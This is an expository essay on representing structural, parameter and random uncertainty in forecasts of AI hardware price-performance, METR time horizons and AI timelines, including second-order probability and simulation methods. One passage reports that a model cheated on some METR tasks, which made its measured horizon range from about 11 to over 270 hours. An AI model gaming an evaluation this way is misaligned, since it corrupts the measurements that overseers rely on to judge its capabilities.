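# Representing structural model uncertainty in forecasts of AI hardware and progress

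## Random variability, unknown parameters and unknown structure

A forecast of computing hardware or AI progress usually starts from a record of past growth and a rule for extending it. Investors, chip designers, governments and AI safety researchers rely on such forecasts to judge how much computing power will be on sale in five years, or when AI systems will take over some kind of work that only people can do today. The forecasts can be wrong for different reasons. An unforeseeable event may intervene. The forecaster may also have chosen the wrong kind of curve, or the right kind with the wrong growth rate. These errors call for different remedies and accumulate differently as a forecast gets longer, so it helps to analyze them separately before combining them.

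### What forecasters predict, and in what units

Most such forecasts concern one of four quantities. Price-performance is the number of computing operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it in inflation-adjusted dollars for graphics processing units, the chips used to train most AI systems. *Chip performance per dollar*, from the research institute Epoch AI, instead averages over all the AI chips sold in a quarter, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it, and puts the growth of that average at about 49% a year since 2023. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one AI model. For frontier language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

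METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates time horizons by timing skilled people on a collection of software and research tasks and then running AI systems on the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this procedure step by step. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, so a system with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

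The remaining quantity is the year in which AI reaches some defined milestone. A probability distribution over that year is called a timeline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines one such milestone, artificial general intelligence, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of fields.

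Price-performance, training compute and the time horizon all grow by multiplication, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios and steady percentage growth is a straight line. Epoch AI also gives its growth rates in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and 49% growth is 0.17. Because multiplying figures adds their logarithms, five years at 0.7 make 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

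Uncertainty about these quantities also tends to be multiplicative. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon of any AI system at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). These bounds are 9 hours below the median and 16 hours above it, but as ratios the two sides are nearly equal, at 1.6 and 1.7. The range also adds information to the median, since two people can both give a median of 24 hours when only one of them would be astonished by 40.

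By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for its predecessor two and a half months earlier. Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. The reason is hard to determine. She had relied on the long-run growth rate, and recent growth may have been faster, but the new measurement was also very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasters can rarely identify the cause of an error from a single miss, which is one reason to set out the possible causes in advance.

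### Three sources of error

Random variability is the spread of outcomes that would remain even if the forecaster knew the right model and the values of all its constants. Risk analysts also call it aleatory uncertainty. In a hardware forecast, it might include a batch of faulty wafers or the quarter in which a large customer's order happens to fall.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the values of the constants in a given model. One such constant is the annual growth rate of price-performance, which Epoch AI estimated at 49% by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of price-performance over twelve quarters. When Epoch AI resampled the data and refitted the line many times, 90% of the estimates fell between 36% and 66% a year. The differences compound over ten years, so price-performance would grow 22-fold at 36% a year, 54-fold at 49% and 159-fold at 66%.

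Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the right form of model, including which variables belong in it, how they affect one another, and what shape the trend has. The interval from 36% to 66% includes none of this uncertainty, because all of those refits were straight lines. Structural uncertainty can be very large in forecasts of milestones. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that AI systems already speed up AI research and asks whether the speed-up compounds. If it does, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

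Parameter and structural uncertainty together make up epistemic uncertainty, the part that more knowledge could in principle reduce, but they require different kinds of knowledge. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) separate uncertainty due to finite data, which shrinks as data accumulate, from uncertainty due to using the wrong family of models, which persists however much data arrive until someone changes the family. They add a third kind for models used under conditions unlike those that produced the data. Another twelve quarters of chip sales would narrow the range around 49%, but they would not make a straight line the right model if the true trend is curved. Extending a line fitted to 2023 to 2025 out to 2035 would also mean using it under conditions unlike those that produced its data.

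Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, gives a way to add the pieces up. Write Y for the outcome, M for the model and θ for the constants inside it. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M, θ)] + E[Var(E[Y | M, θ] | M)] + Var(E[Y | M]).

Here E means "average of", and the vertical bar means "given". The total variance is the average variance within a model whose constants are known, plus the variance from not knowing those constants, plus the variance between the models' mean forecasts. Haußmann and colleagues give the version with two terms, random and epistemic, which is usually called the law of total variance. Applying the law twice, once to the models and once to the constants inside each, produces the three terms.

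The sum is exact for any distributions, but it requires probabilities for the constants and the models. Some risk analysts object to assigning these probabilities and would use probability only for random variability, representing ignorance by other means. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) mentions the objection and adopts the majority position of treating a probability as a degree of belief or simply as a convenient tool. The distribution over Y that results from this averaging is the predictive distribution, which is what a user of the forecast normally sees.

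### A coin of unknown bias

In ten tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 5 and the variance is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5, all of it due to random variability.

Now suppose the coin comes from a box that holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin. One kind lands heads with probability 0.2, the other with probability 0.8, and the two look identical. Any single toss still has an even chance of heads, and the expected count is still 5. But the variance is now 10.6, more than four times as large. The variance within either kind is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The expected count is 2 for one kind and 8 for the other, each 3 away from 5, so the difference between kinds adds 3² = 9.

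A forecaster who considers only that each toss has a 50% chance of heads will report a variance of 2.5 and put the chance of eight or more heads at about 5%, when it is really 34%. Exactly five heads is the most likely result for a fair coin, at 25%, but here its probability is less than 3%.

The variance is higher because all ten tosses share one unknown bias. If each toss used a new coin from the box, the biases would offset one another and the variance would fall back to 2.5. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, point out that in engineering, epistemic uncertainty can make seemingly independent random events dependent, and an analyst who misjudges the type of uncertainty can miss this dependence. With the bent coin, one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.68.

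The variance of the number of heads in n tosses of the bent coin is 0.16n + 0.09n². The random part grows in proportion to n and the shared part in proportion to n², so the shared part makes up 85% of the variance at ten tosses and 98% at a hundred. For a fair coin, the proportion of heads in a hundred tosses has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.05. For the bent coin it is 0.30, and no number of tosses will bring it below that.

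The years of a long forecast are like tosses of this coin. Good and bad years for chip prices partly cancel out. But if the assumed growth rate is too high, it is too high every year, so the errors do not average out. The same is true of a model with the wrong shape, and its error often grows each year.

The same thing happens inside the measurements. METR's calculation treats the human completion time of each task as exactly known, although often only a few people attempted the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error across the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

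Yet the doubling time of the horizon moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at recent growth rates shifts the date of any given horizon by roughly five to eight months. An error shared by every observation can therefore do only modest harm if it affects just the level of the trend, but errors that affect the slope are more damaging. ErnestScribbler describes a possible slope error that the available data could not rule out, which is that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks.

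### How the shares change as the forecast gets longer

METR's figures can illustrate the three terms together. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole record, which begins with AI models from 2019, and 130.8 days for AI models from 2023 onwards. This example bases a forecasting model on each doubling time and gives each a weight of one half. In the first, the rate has been constant throughout and the horizon doubles 1.86 times a year. In the second, the rate changed in 2023 and the horizon now doubles 2.79 times a year. The example assumes that the rate in each forecasting model is uncertain by 0.2 doublings a year, about the size of error that METR's published intervals suggest. It also assumes that every year brings an independent surprise of 0.5 doublings, a number invented for the example.

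| Years ahead | Random variability | Parameters | Structure | Total variance (squared doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 (49%) | 0.04 (8%) | 0.22 (43%) | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 (33%) | 0.16 (10%) | 0.87 (57%) | 1.53 |
| 5 | 1.25 (16%) | 1.00 (13%) | 5.45 (71%) | 7.70 |

After one year, the random surprises are the largest single source of variance. After five years, they account for a sixth of the variance, and the choice between the two models accounts for most of the rest. The typical error after five years is 2.8 doublings, or a factor of nearly seven.

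These could fairly be described as one model with an unknown rate, or one model with an unknown date at which the rate changed. That would move the 71% from the structure column to the parameter column without changing the total. The boundary between parameters and structure depends on how large a model one is willing to write down, and most forecasters use "structure" for the differences they have not managed to express as a number inside a single model.

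The best-known attempt to carry out this kind of partition on real forecasts comes from climate science. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, took twenty-first-century temperature predictions from 15 global climate models, each run under three greenhouse gas emissions scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 predictions. They estimated internal variability, the natural fluctuation of the climate, from the deviations around the curves, and held it constant over time. They estimated model uncertainty from the spread between the curves of different models under the same scenario, and scenario uncertainty from the spread between the three scenarios after averaging over the models. They assumed that these three sources of uncertainty do not interact, so the total variance is their sum.

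For the coming decade, internal variability made up 40% to 60% of the total uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere and made up more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth, the emissions scenario was the largest source over much of the globe, though still not near the poles. Scenarios contributed very little in about the first thirty years because the climate responds slowly to changes in emissions.

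They also found that uncertainty relative to the size of the predicted warming first shrinks and then grows, with a low point about forty years ahead for the global average. In the near term, the warming is small compared with natural variability, and in the long term, the models and scenarios diverge. Something similar holds for chips. According to Epoch AI, price-performance rose about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The average rate of 49% a year would have been badly wrong for a single year in either period, though it necessarily fits the three years as a whole.

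The ordering probably carries over to AI, with random variability mattering most early on and structure later, but the time scale does not. A change in emissions takes decades to separate the temperature curves, whereas Epoch AI estimates that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so a decision about whether to invest affects a forecast of training compute almost at once. Scenario uncertainty, as Hawkins and Sutton call it, would therefore matter in an AI forecast within a few years.

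An AI forecaster who copied this method would also inherit its weaknesses. Hawkins and Sutton used the 15 models that happened to have data available. They concede that these models do not cover the full range consistent with the historical record, and they regard each of their estimates as a likely lower limit. The scenario term is the variance of three equally weighted storylines, so adding a more extreme fourth would have increased it. The method also measures how far the models disagree with one another, which, as Hawkins and Sutton say explicitly, need not match how far the models will turn out to be from the truth. A mistake shared by all the models would not show up in the spread between them, for the same reason that ten tosses of the bent coin were so much less predictable than they looked.

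Their comparison with an earlier study shows how much the result depends on what is varied. Cox and Stephenson had produced a similar partition in 2007 by changing one very simple climate model's sensitivity to greenhouse gases, which varies a parameter but not the structure. For predictions forty years ahead, they put the relative contribution of internal variability at about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 in Hawkins and Sutton.

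### Where does randomness end?

Research can reduce part of the random term, which has so far seemed irreducible. Hawkins and Sutton cite a forecasting system that halved the error variance of its ten-year global temperature forecasts by starting from the measured state of the oceans. Part of what had been treated as natural fluctuation was therefore ignorance of the starting point. In forecasts further ahead, knowing the starting point no longer helps, because the climate system is chaotic.

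Many textbooks and reviews nevertheless treat the distinction between random and epistemic uncertainty as a feature of the world. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes aleatory (random) uncertainty as variability inherent in the system, which would remain even under perfect knowledge. On this view, more data can improve the estimate of the distribution but cannot narrow the distribution itself.

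Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, two structural engineers, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. The same source of uncertainty can therefore change category when the model changes. A die roll is random to a gambler, but someone who had measured the throw precisely enough could calculate the result. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) gives the example of wind speed, which energy modellers treat as random because they lack either the measurements or the computing power to predict it.

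Collecting more of the same data does not reduce random variability, but *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), a guide to sensitivity analysis, notes that adding new predictors to the model can. For example, in a model of chip prices whose only predictor is the date, the slow growth before mid-2024 and the leap afterwards are scatter around a line. Adding the share of spending that goes to each generation of chips explains most of this scatter, even though the chip market itself is the same.

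The textbook view holds without qualification in one case, radioactive decay, which Haußmann and colleagues cite. In standard quantum mechanics, the randomness of decay is a matter of physical law, and no richer model would remove it. But it is hard to think of a forecast of chip prices or time horizons in which this randomness matters much. Surprises in chip prices and time horizons come from factories, budgets, research ideas and governments, and the engineers' argument is stronger for these forecasts because somebody with more information could have foreseen part of each surprise.

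The modeller can choose what to call the coin's bias, but calling it random does not make the ten tosses independent, and a forecast that treats them as independent will still be wrong by a factor of four. It seems better to ask first whether a source of error would recur throughout the forecast, and only then decide what to call it. An error that affects one year but not the next can go into the random term, while one that persists has to enter the model once, as a term shared by all the years.

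Risk analysts have practical reasons for separating random variability from lack of knowledge. In earthquake hazard studies, the widely used guidelines of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee require this separation, and the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of those guidelines, observes that much if not most of the effort they demand goes into handling uncertainty. Users of a hazard estimate want to know how much the experts' lack of knowledge could change it. The separation also shows where research could help, since it cannot reduce the part classed as random. When an item's category is unclear, analysts can move it to the other category, rerun the analysis, and see whether the conclusions that matter for the decision change. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has applied this test to a safety model.

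### A factory fire and an export ban

A fire that closes a large chip factory for six months is effectively random to someone extending a price trend, and partly foreseeable to an insurer who has inspected the wiring and sprinklers. The price forecaster still loses little accuracy by leaving such fires in the random term if they strike factories independently and the lost output returns within a year or so. But the underlying frequency of serious fires is common to all years, and nobody knows it exactly. Li makes a similar point about storms in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. An engineer treats the wind on a building as random but learns its statistics from a limited record, so the description of the randomness is itself uncertain.

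An export ban is also a shock from outside the trend, but it stays in force. It affects many buyers at once, may provoke a ban in return, and can redirect investment for a decade. Entering it as independent yearly noise therefore repeats the mistake of the forecaster who reported 2.5. It would be better to run the forecast separately with and without the ban, as Hawkins and Sutton did with emissions, or to add trade policy to the model as a variable with a probability attached. The second option no longer treats the ban as random variability.

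An export restriction can also appear as progress in a price-performance series. The H20 was a chip that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it as well. In Epoch AI's data, spending on the H20 falls from $4.43 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.86 billion in the second and $0.21 billion in the third, and the chip has no entry for the fourth. The H20 delivered only about a third as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's standard H100, so removing it from the first-quarter figures raises average price-performance by about 9%, even though the restriction left some buyers with fewer options.

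More careful work on rates or trend shapes would not have caught this, because the problem is the choice of quantity. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether an analysis has the right variables and categories, and separates it from aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. He argues that every analysis works with a finite list of variables chosen before the calculation begins. The error bars reflect ignorance about the listed variables only, so omitting a variable does not widen them. His example is the financial risk models in use before 2008, which never generated the joint failure of mortgages across different regions as an outcome. Fauriat argues that sensitivity tests and averages over several models do not help, because they also operate on a list, and a formal procedure for checking the list would need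 its own list of things to check.

This seems right about any single calculation but somewhat too pessimistic about forecasting as a practice. A forecaster can apply the same method to past data and see how often reality fell outside the stated range. Those misses include ones caused by variables nobody had thought of, so they offer a rough guide to how much wider the range should be. Fauriat replies that someone also has to choose which past forecasts count as comparable. That is true, and for AI the comparable record is short. But a rough correction from an imperfect record is better than none, and Fauriat himself recommends adding an allowance for whatever the analysis may have missed.

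The same doubt applies to the time horizon. METR's method assumes that the difficulty of a task for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the relation is nearly linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and so count as equal progress in a trend line fitted to the horizons on a log scale.

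At the upper end, the measure has begun to depend on scoring rules. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. In November, METR's next update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

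When forecasting dates, the choice of quantity can matter more than everything else. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing the wording within a single definition moved the answers by another ten to fifteen years. None of the three terms in the variance formula includes the 69-year gap between the medians, because the formula applies only after Y has been defined.

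## Second-order probability: what it adds and what it does not

The example of the box of bent coins has two layers of probability. Each coin has a 0.2 or 0.8 chance of landing heads, and the forecaster gives each of those chances a weight of one half. The weights are a second-order probability, which is a probability distribution over other probabilities, or over the models that produce them.

Averaging reduces the two layers to one number. If an event A has possible probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the forecaster gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to one, then

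P(A) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

For the coin, the average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. When p can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum. Henry Kyburg explains in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013, first given at a workshop in 1987) why a person's probability for A must equal this average. If it didn't, the person would in effect have two prices for the same bet, and an opponent could exploit the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* gives a general form of this rule under the name Miller's principle.

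If everything averages to 0.5 anyway, the upper layer can look like decoration. Several distinguished probabilists have thought so.

### Two forecasters who both say 50%

Suppose two forecasters both give a 50% chance that some hardware milestone will arrive next year. The confident forecaster is sure the chance is 50% every year until the milestone arrives. The doubtful forecaster thinks the chance is either 10% every year or 90% every year, and considers the two equally likely.

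The two forecasters would accept the same bets on next year, but they disagree about the probability of two misses in a row. The confident forecaster puts it at 0.5² = 0.25, and the doubtful one puts it at half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1², or 0.41.

They also react differently to a miss. A miss is nine times as likely under the 10% rate as under the 90% rate, so by Bayes' theorem the doubtful forecaster's weight on the 10% rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Their forecast for the following year is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The confident forecaster had no doubt about the rate, so their forecast stays at 0.50.

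| | Confident forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone reached within 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| Within 2 years | 75% | 59% |
| Within 5 years | 97% | 70% |
| Within 10 years | 99.9% | 83% |
| First year by which the chance is at least 90% | year 4 | year 16 |
| Average wait | 2 years | 5.6 years |

The two timelines have the same median but different tails, so a survey that collected only medians would show perfect agreement. Among forecasters who give the same chance for next year, those who are unsure of the value of a constant yearly rate always give a higher probability to a long run of misses, because the low rates they consider possible raise that probability more than the high rates lower it.

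### From a feeling of sureness to a formal theory

The idea began with the observation that people feel sure of some of their probabilities and unsure of others. According to Kyburg, the statistician Leonard Savage admitted to this feeling in 1954 but found only one use for it. When a person's probabilities contradict one another, the person should revise the ones they feel less sure of.

Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, written for the same workshop as Kyburg's paper, places the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 book on estimating probabilities in a respectable tradition of work on higher-order probabilities. In 1980 the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that a correct account of belief needs higher-order probabilities, partly because they describe how beliefs change. In Kyburg's illustration, someone is almost certain that a coin's chance of heads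 is a half, but only 50% confident in a judgement that a person in a blue suit will choose a blue tie with probability 0.8. New evidence will change the second judgement more easily. Haim Gaifman and Zoltan Domotor then supplied axioms and models that satisfy them, showing that reasoning about probabilities of probabilities is at least consistent.

Engineers arrived at the idea through a practical problem. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, observe that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, such as the chance of an accident plotted against the number of deaths, someone asks "How confident are you in the curve?" The question seems to have no meaning if the curve already expresses the analyst's confidence. Kaplan and Garrick give it a meaning by distinguishing frequency, the result of a repeated experiment that may be imaginary, from probability, a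 degree of belief. A person asked about the next toss of a coin gives one number, the probability of heads. The same person gives a curve when asked what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, with a probability for each possible share. Kaplan and Garrick call this format "probability of frequency". The mean of the curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but it does not determine the rest of the curve.

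In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes imagines a robot that reasons from every fact it has ever learned and so gets slower as it ages. To save memory, Jaynes wants the robot to store general conclusions and forget the details. He does this with a set of propositions A_p, one for each number p, defined so that anyone who learned A_p would give A the probability p. The web article *Ap distribution* (2024) describes these propositions as building blocks for a state of belief about A. For a coin, the robot can discard its record of past tosses and keep one distribution over the A_p, which it updates after each new toss. Carefully examining a penny concentrates that distribution near p = 0.5.

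Second-order probability uses unusual notation for a familiar statistical idea. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *the ap distribution* points out that textbooks call the same object an unknown parameter. A model with an uncertain growth rate for price-performance therefore already uses second-order probability, at least if it also includes random variability around the trend.

### The case that the second layer is redundant

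One objection to second-order probability is that it makes no difference to decisions. A rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which means averaging over the possible probabilities and the possible outcomes. Kyburg shows that these averages can be taken in either order. Averaging over the probabilities first leaves a single probability for each outcome, which is all the decision requires. Pearl agrees that someone who must bet once on a gambler's suspect coin, with no idea which way it leans, has to treat it as fair.

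This is correct for one bet on one event, but not for a ticket that pays a dollar if the milestone is not reached in either of the next two years. The confident forecaster should pay at most 25 cents for that ticket, and the doubtful one at most 41. An observer watching them trade these tickets could tell them apart, even though their prices for next year alone are identical. Kyburg himself concedes that many joint distributions have the same marginals (the separate distributions of each variable), so a person who keeps only the marginals may lose information.

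Another worry is that the layers never stop, because if a probability of 0.5 needs a probability attached to it, then so does that one. Kyburg mentions writers who accepted an unending sequence. The two-forecaster example can test whether another layer changes the forecasts. Suppose the doubtful forecaster is unsure about the equal weights, and thinks the weight on the 10% rate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The average weight is still 0.5, so two misses still have probability 0.41, the forecast after one miss is still 0.18, and the probabilities of all longer sequences are also unchanged. The third layer has no effect because this milestone has only one rate, so no later evidence could help the forecaster tell which of the two weights is right.

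A third layer does matter when several rates come from a common source. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of analysts estimating how often a turbine at one nuclear power plant will shut down. The analysts use records from similar plants to estimate how much the shutdown frequency varies from plant to plant, then combine this estimate with the plant's own record. The third layer matters here because the variation between plants affects the frequencies at many plants, just as each frequency affects many years at one plant. A forecaster can stop adding layers once no quantities in the forecast would share the next one.

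The most basic objection is that if P(A) is my degree of belief in A, I presumably already know what it is. Uchii (2022), in *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence*, first printed in 1973, makes this an axiom, so that a coherent person has probability p for a hypothesis exactly when that person is certain of having that probability. The second-order distribution then always puts all its weight on one number. Pearl adds that no observation could settle the value either, because once the event has happened or failed to happen, its probability is one or zero. In a 2001 mailing-list exchange, *"Higher-order" probabilities*, Kathryn Laskey asked whether higher-order probabilities therefore commit us to "true" probabilities in the world. The reply was that Jaynes would have called talk of true probabilities a fallacy, because it treats a state of information as a property of things.

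The best reply is that all of this is true, but the second layer of probability is not about one's own beliefs. For Kaplan and Garrick, it is about a frequency in a very long experiment. That works for turbines, but such an experiment is hard to imagine for a milestone that AI will reach only once. Bruno de Finetti suggested a better interpretation for such cases, which Pearl develops. A forecaster is unsure of a probability if learning the outcome of other unknown events, called contingencies, would change it substantially.

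Pearl's example is a coin minted in a gambler's basement. With probability 0.8 it is fair, with probability 0.1 it lands heads 60% of the time, and with probability 0.1 it lands heads 40% of the time. The chance of heads therefore has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.002. The three weights describe what may have happened in the basement, which someone could discover. The doubtful forecaster's 10% and 90% also need to correspond to discoverable facts, such as whether a manufacturer has solved a problem with its production line.

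De Finetti also saw a danger in this, because a forecaster who chooses the contingencies cleverly can produce any second-order distribution that is consistent with the average. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that rings if and only if the coin lands heads. If the bell counts as a contingency, the probability of heads becomes either zero or one, and all confidence in the figure of 0.5 disappears, although nobody would feel less sure of 0.5 for an ordinary coin after hearing about the bell. Pearl therefore excludes consequences of the event and admits only its direct causes and the direct causes of whatever has been observed. Forecasters must still choose how much detail to model, and a model with the full physics of the toss would again give zero or one for each possible throw. The spread of a second-order distribution thus depends on the forecaster's model as well as on the event, much as Der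 Kiureghian and Ditlevsen found for the line between random and epistemic uncertainty. A forecaster who reports such a spread should say which unknown facts it covers.

Kyburg and Pearl both conclude that second-order probabilities add nothing to the theory of uncertainty, because an ordinary joint distribution over contingencies and outcomes already contains them. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) expresses the same view in modern terms, treating higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations within a single model. This seems mathematically right. De Finetti proved a kind of converse. If a series of yes-or-no events could continue indefinitely and their order does not affect their joint probability, then the probabilities of all possible sequences determine a unique distribution over the long-run rate. A forecaster who is unsure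 of the rate could therefore convey all of that uncertainty by listing probabilities for sequences, without mentioning a rate.

But published forecasts rarely include the joint distribution. They give one probability or a median date, which doesn't show how the two forecasters differed. Reporting a distribution over rates is usually the shortest way to show this.

### Learning, repetition and the price of a study

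For an event that can happen in any year, such as a doubling of the time horizon, two numbers describe everything about the next two years. Let m be the average of the possible rates and v their variance. Then

P(two misses) = (1 − m)² + v,

P(event next year, after one hit) = m + v/m,

P(event next year, after one miss) = m − v/(1 − m).

Both forecasters have m = 0.5, but v is 0 for the confident one and 0.4² = 0.16 for the doubtful one. For the doubtful forecaster, the formulas give a 0.41 probability of two misses, and a revised forecast of 0.82 after a hit or 0.18 after a miss. So v measures both how strongly outcomes in different years are correlated and how far one year's evidence will move the forecast. It does not indicate which way the forecast will move, since 0.82 and 0.18 are equally likely and average to the current 0.5, and a forecaster who expected an upward revision should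 already have made it.

More evidence usually reduces the variance v, but it can increase it. If we had proof that the gambler had tampered with Pearl's coin but didn't know which side the tampering favored, the chance of heads would stay at 0.5 and v would rise from 0.002 to 0.01.

The second layer also determines how much a forecaster should pay for research. Suppose a cloud company can reserve factory capacity for $4 million. The reservation is worth $10 million if the milestone arrives next year and nothing otherwise. At a 50% chance the expected profit is $1 million, so both forecasters would reserve. The confident forecaster would pay nothing for a study that reveals the true yearly rate. The doubtful forecaster expects the company to make $5 million on average by reserving if the study shows a 90% rate, and to decline and lose nothing if it shows a 10% rate. With the study the expected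 profit is $2.5 million, so the study is worth up to $1.5 million. Even observing one comparable year, governed by the same rate, is worth $1.1 million, because a miss would lower the forecast to 18% and the company would decline.

Pearl quotes a medical case in which the probability stays the same but the doctor becomes more confident in it. Judging only by the clinic's past patients, a patient referred to a specialist has a 10% chance of stomach cancer. The specialist first asks many questions. If the estimate is still 10% afterwards, the specialist may order an endoscopy (an internal examination with a camera), since no further question would change the estimate much. Pearl adds that if a stubborn patient refuses to answer, further questions will not change the 10% either, yet the doctor is no surer of it. Confidence in a probability depends on how much the unknown facts would change it,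 and the value of a study also depends on whether anyone can find those facts. This affects AI forecasts because some of the facts that would narrow a timeline are held by companies that do not publish them.

### Simulating with two loops

Most forecasts are too complicated for formulas like these, so forecasters simulate. To preserve both layers, they can put one loop inside another.

1. Draw a model according to the weights on the models, and then draw values for its constants.
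2. Keep the model and constants fixed, and simulate many futures, with fresh random events in each.
3. Record a summary of those futures, such as the share in which the milestone arrives within five years.
4. Return to the first step, and repeat many times.

The outer loop represents epistemic uncertainty, and the inner loop represents random variability. Each pass through the outer loop yields one probability, or one curve of probabilities by date. Together, the curves form the second-order distribution, which Kaplan and Garrick draw as a family of risk curves. The average of the curves is the predictive distribution.

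For the doubtful forecaster, half the outer passes give a 59% chance that the milestone will still not have been reached after five years, and the other half give a 1 in 100,000 chance, so the average is about 30%.

A programmer can save time by merging the loops, so that the simulation draws a new rate for every simulated future. The average is still 30%, which is enough for a single decision. But the output is now a set of yes-or-no results, 30% of them misses, and a forecaster who was sure of 30% would produce the same set. The simulation can no longer show how much the answer depends on the unknown rate, or how far studying that rate might move it. Kaplan and Garrick accept that analysts sometimes have to reduce a family of curves to one number, but warn that doing so loses a great deal of information.

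Merging the loops by drawing a new rate for every year also gives the wrong average. Each year then has an independent 50% chance of reaching the milestone, so the probability that it has not been reached after five years falls from 30% to 3%. This mistake is easy to make in a spreadsheet by putting the growth rate's distribution in every year's row and letting the software draw from each one separately.

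The inner loop also has to sample enough futures. With only ten in each outer pass, chance variation within the passes would inflate the variance between them by about 14% in this example, and with a hundred by about 1.4%. When each run takes a lot of computation, Pearl suggests calculating only the three or four most likely combinations of contingencies and seeing how much the answer changes. People do something similar when they justify a lack of confidence by imagining a few scenarios. This shortcut will miss unlikely combinations with large effects, which sometimes dominate the tail.

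### Self-accelerating research with random breakthroughs

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, analyse a model of AI progress in which the two layers behave very differently. AI systems do the AI research, so better software produces further improvements sooner. The growth law comes from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues at a Cambridge research programme:

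dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β.

A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how research output rises with research labour, and β how fast new ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite at a finite date. Chan and colleagues take this infinity as a sign that the model has broken down by then. Their central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so ε = 0.39.

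A smooth law of this kind gives a single date with no spread. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and their curve reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues note that the population was still finite a month before that date.

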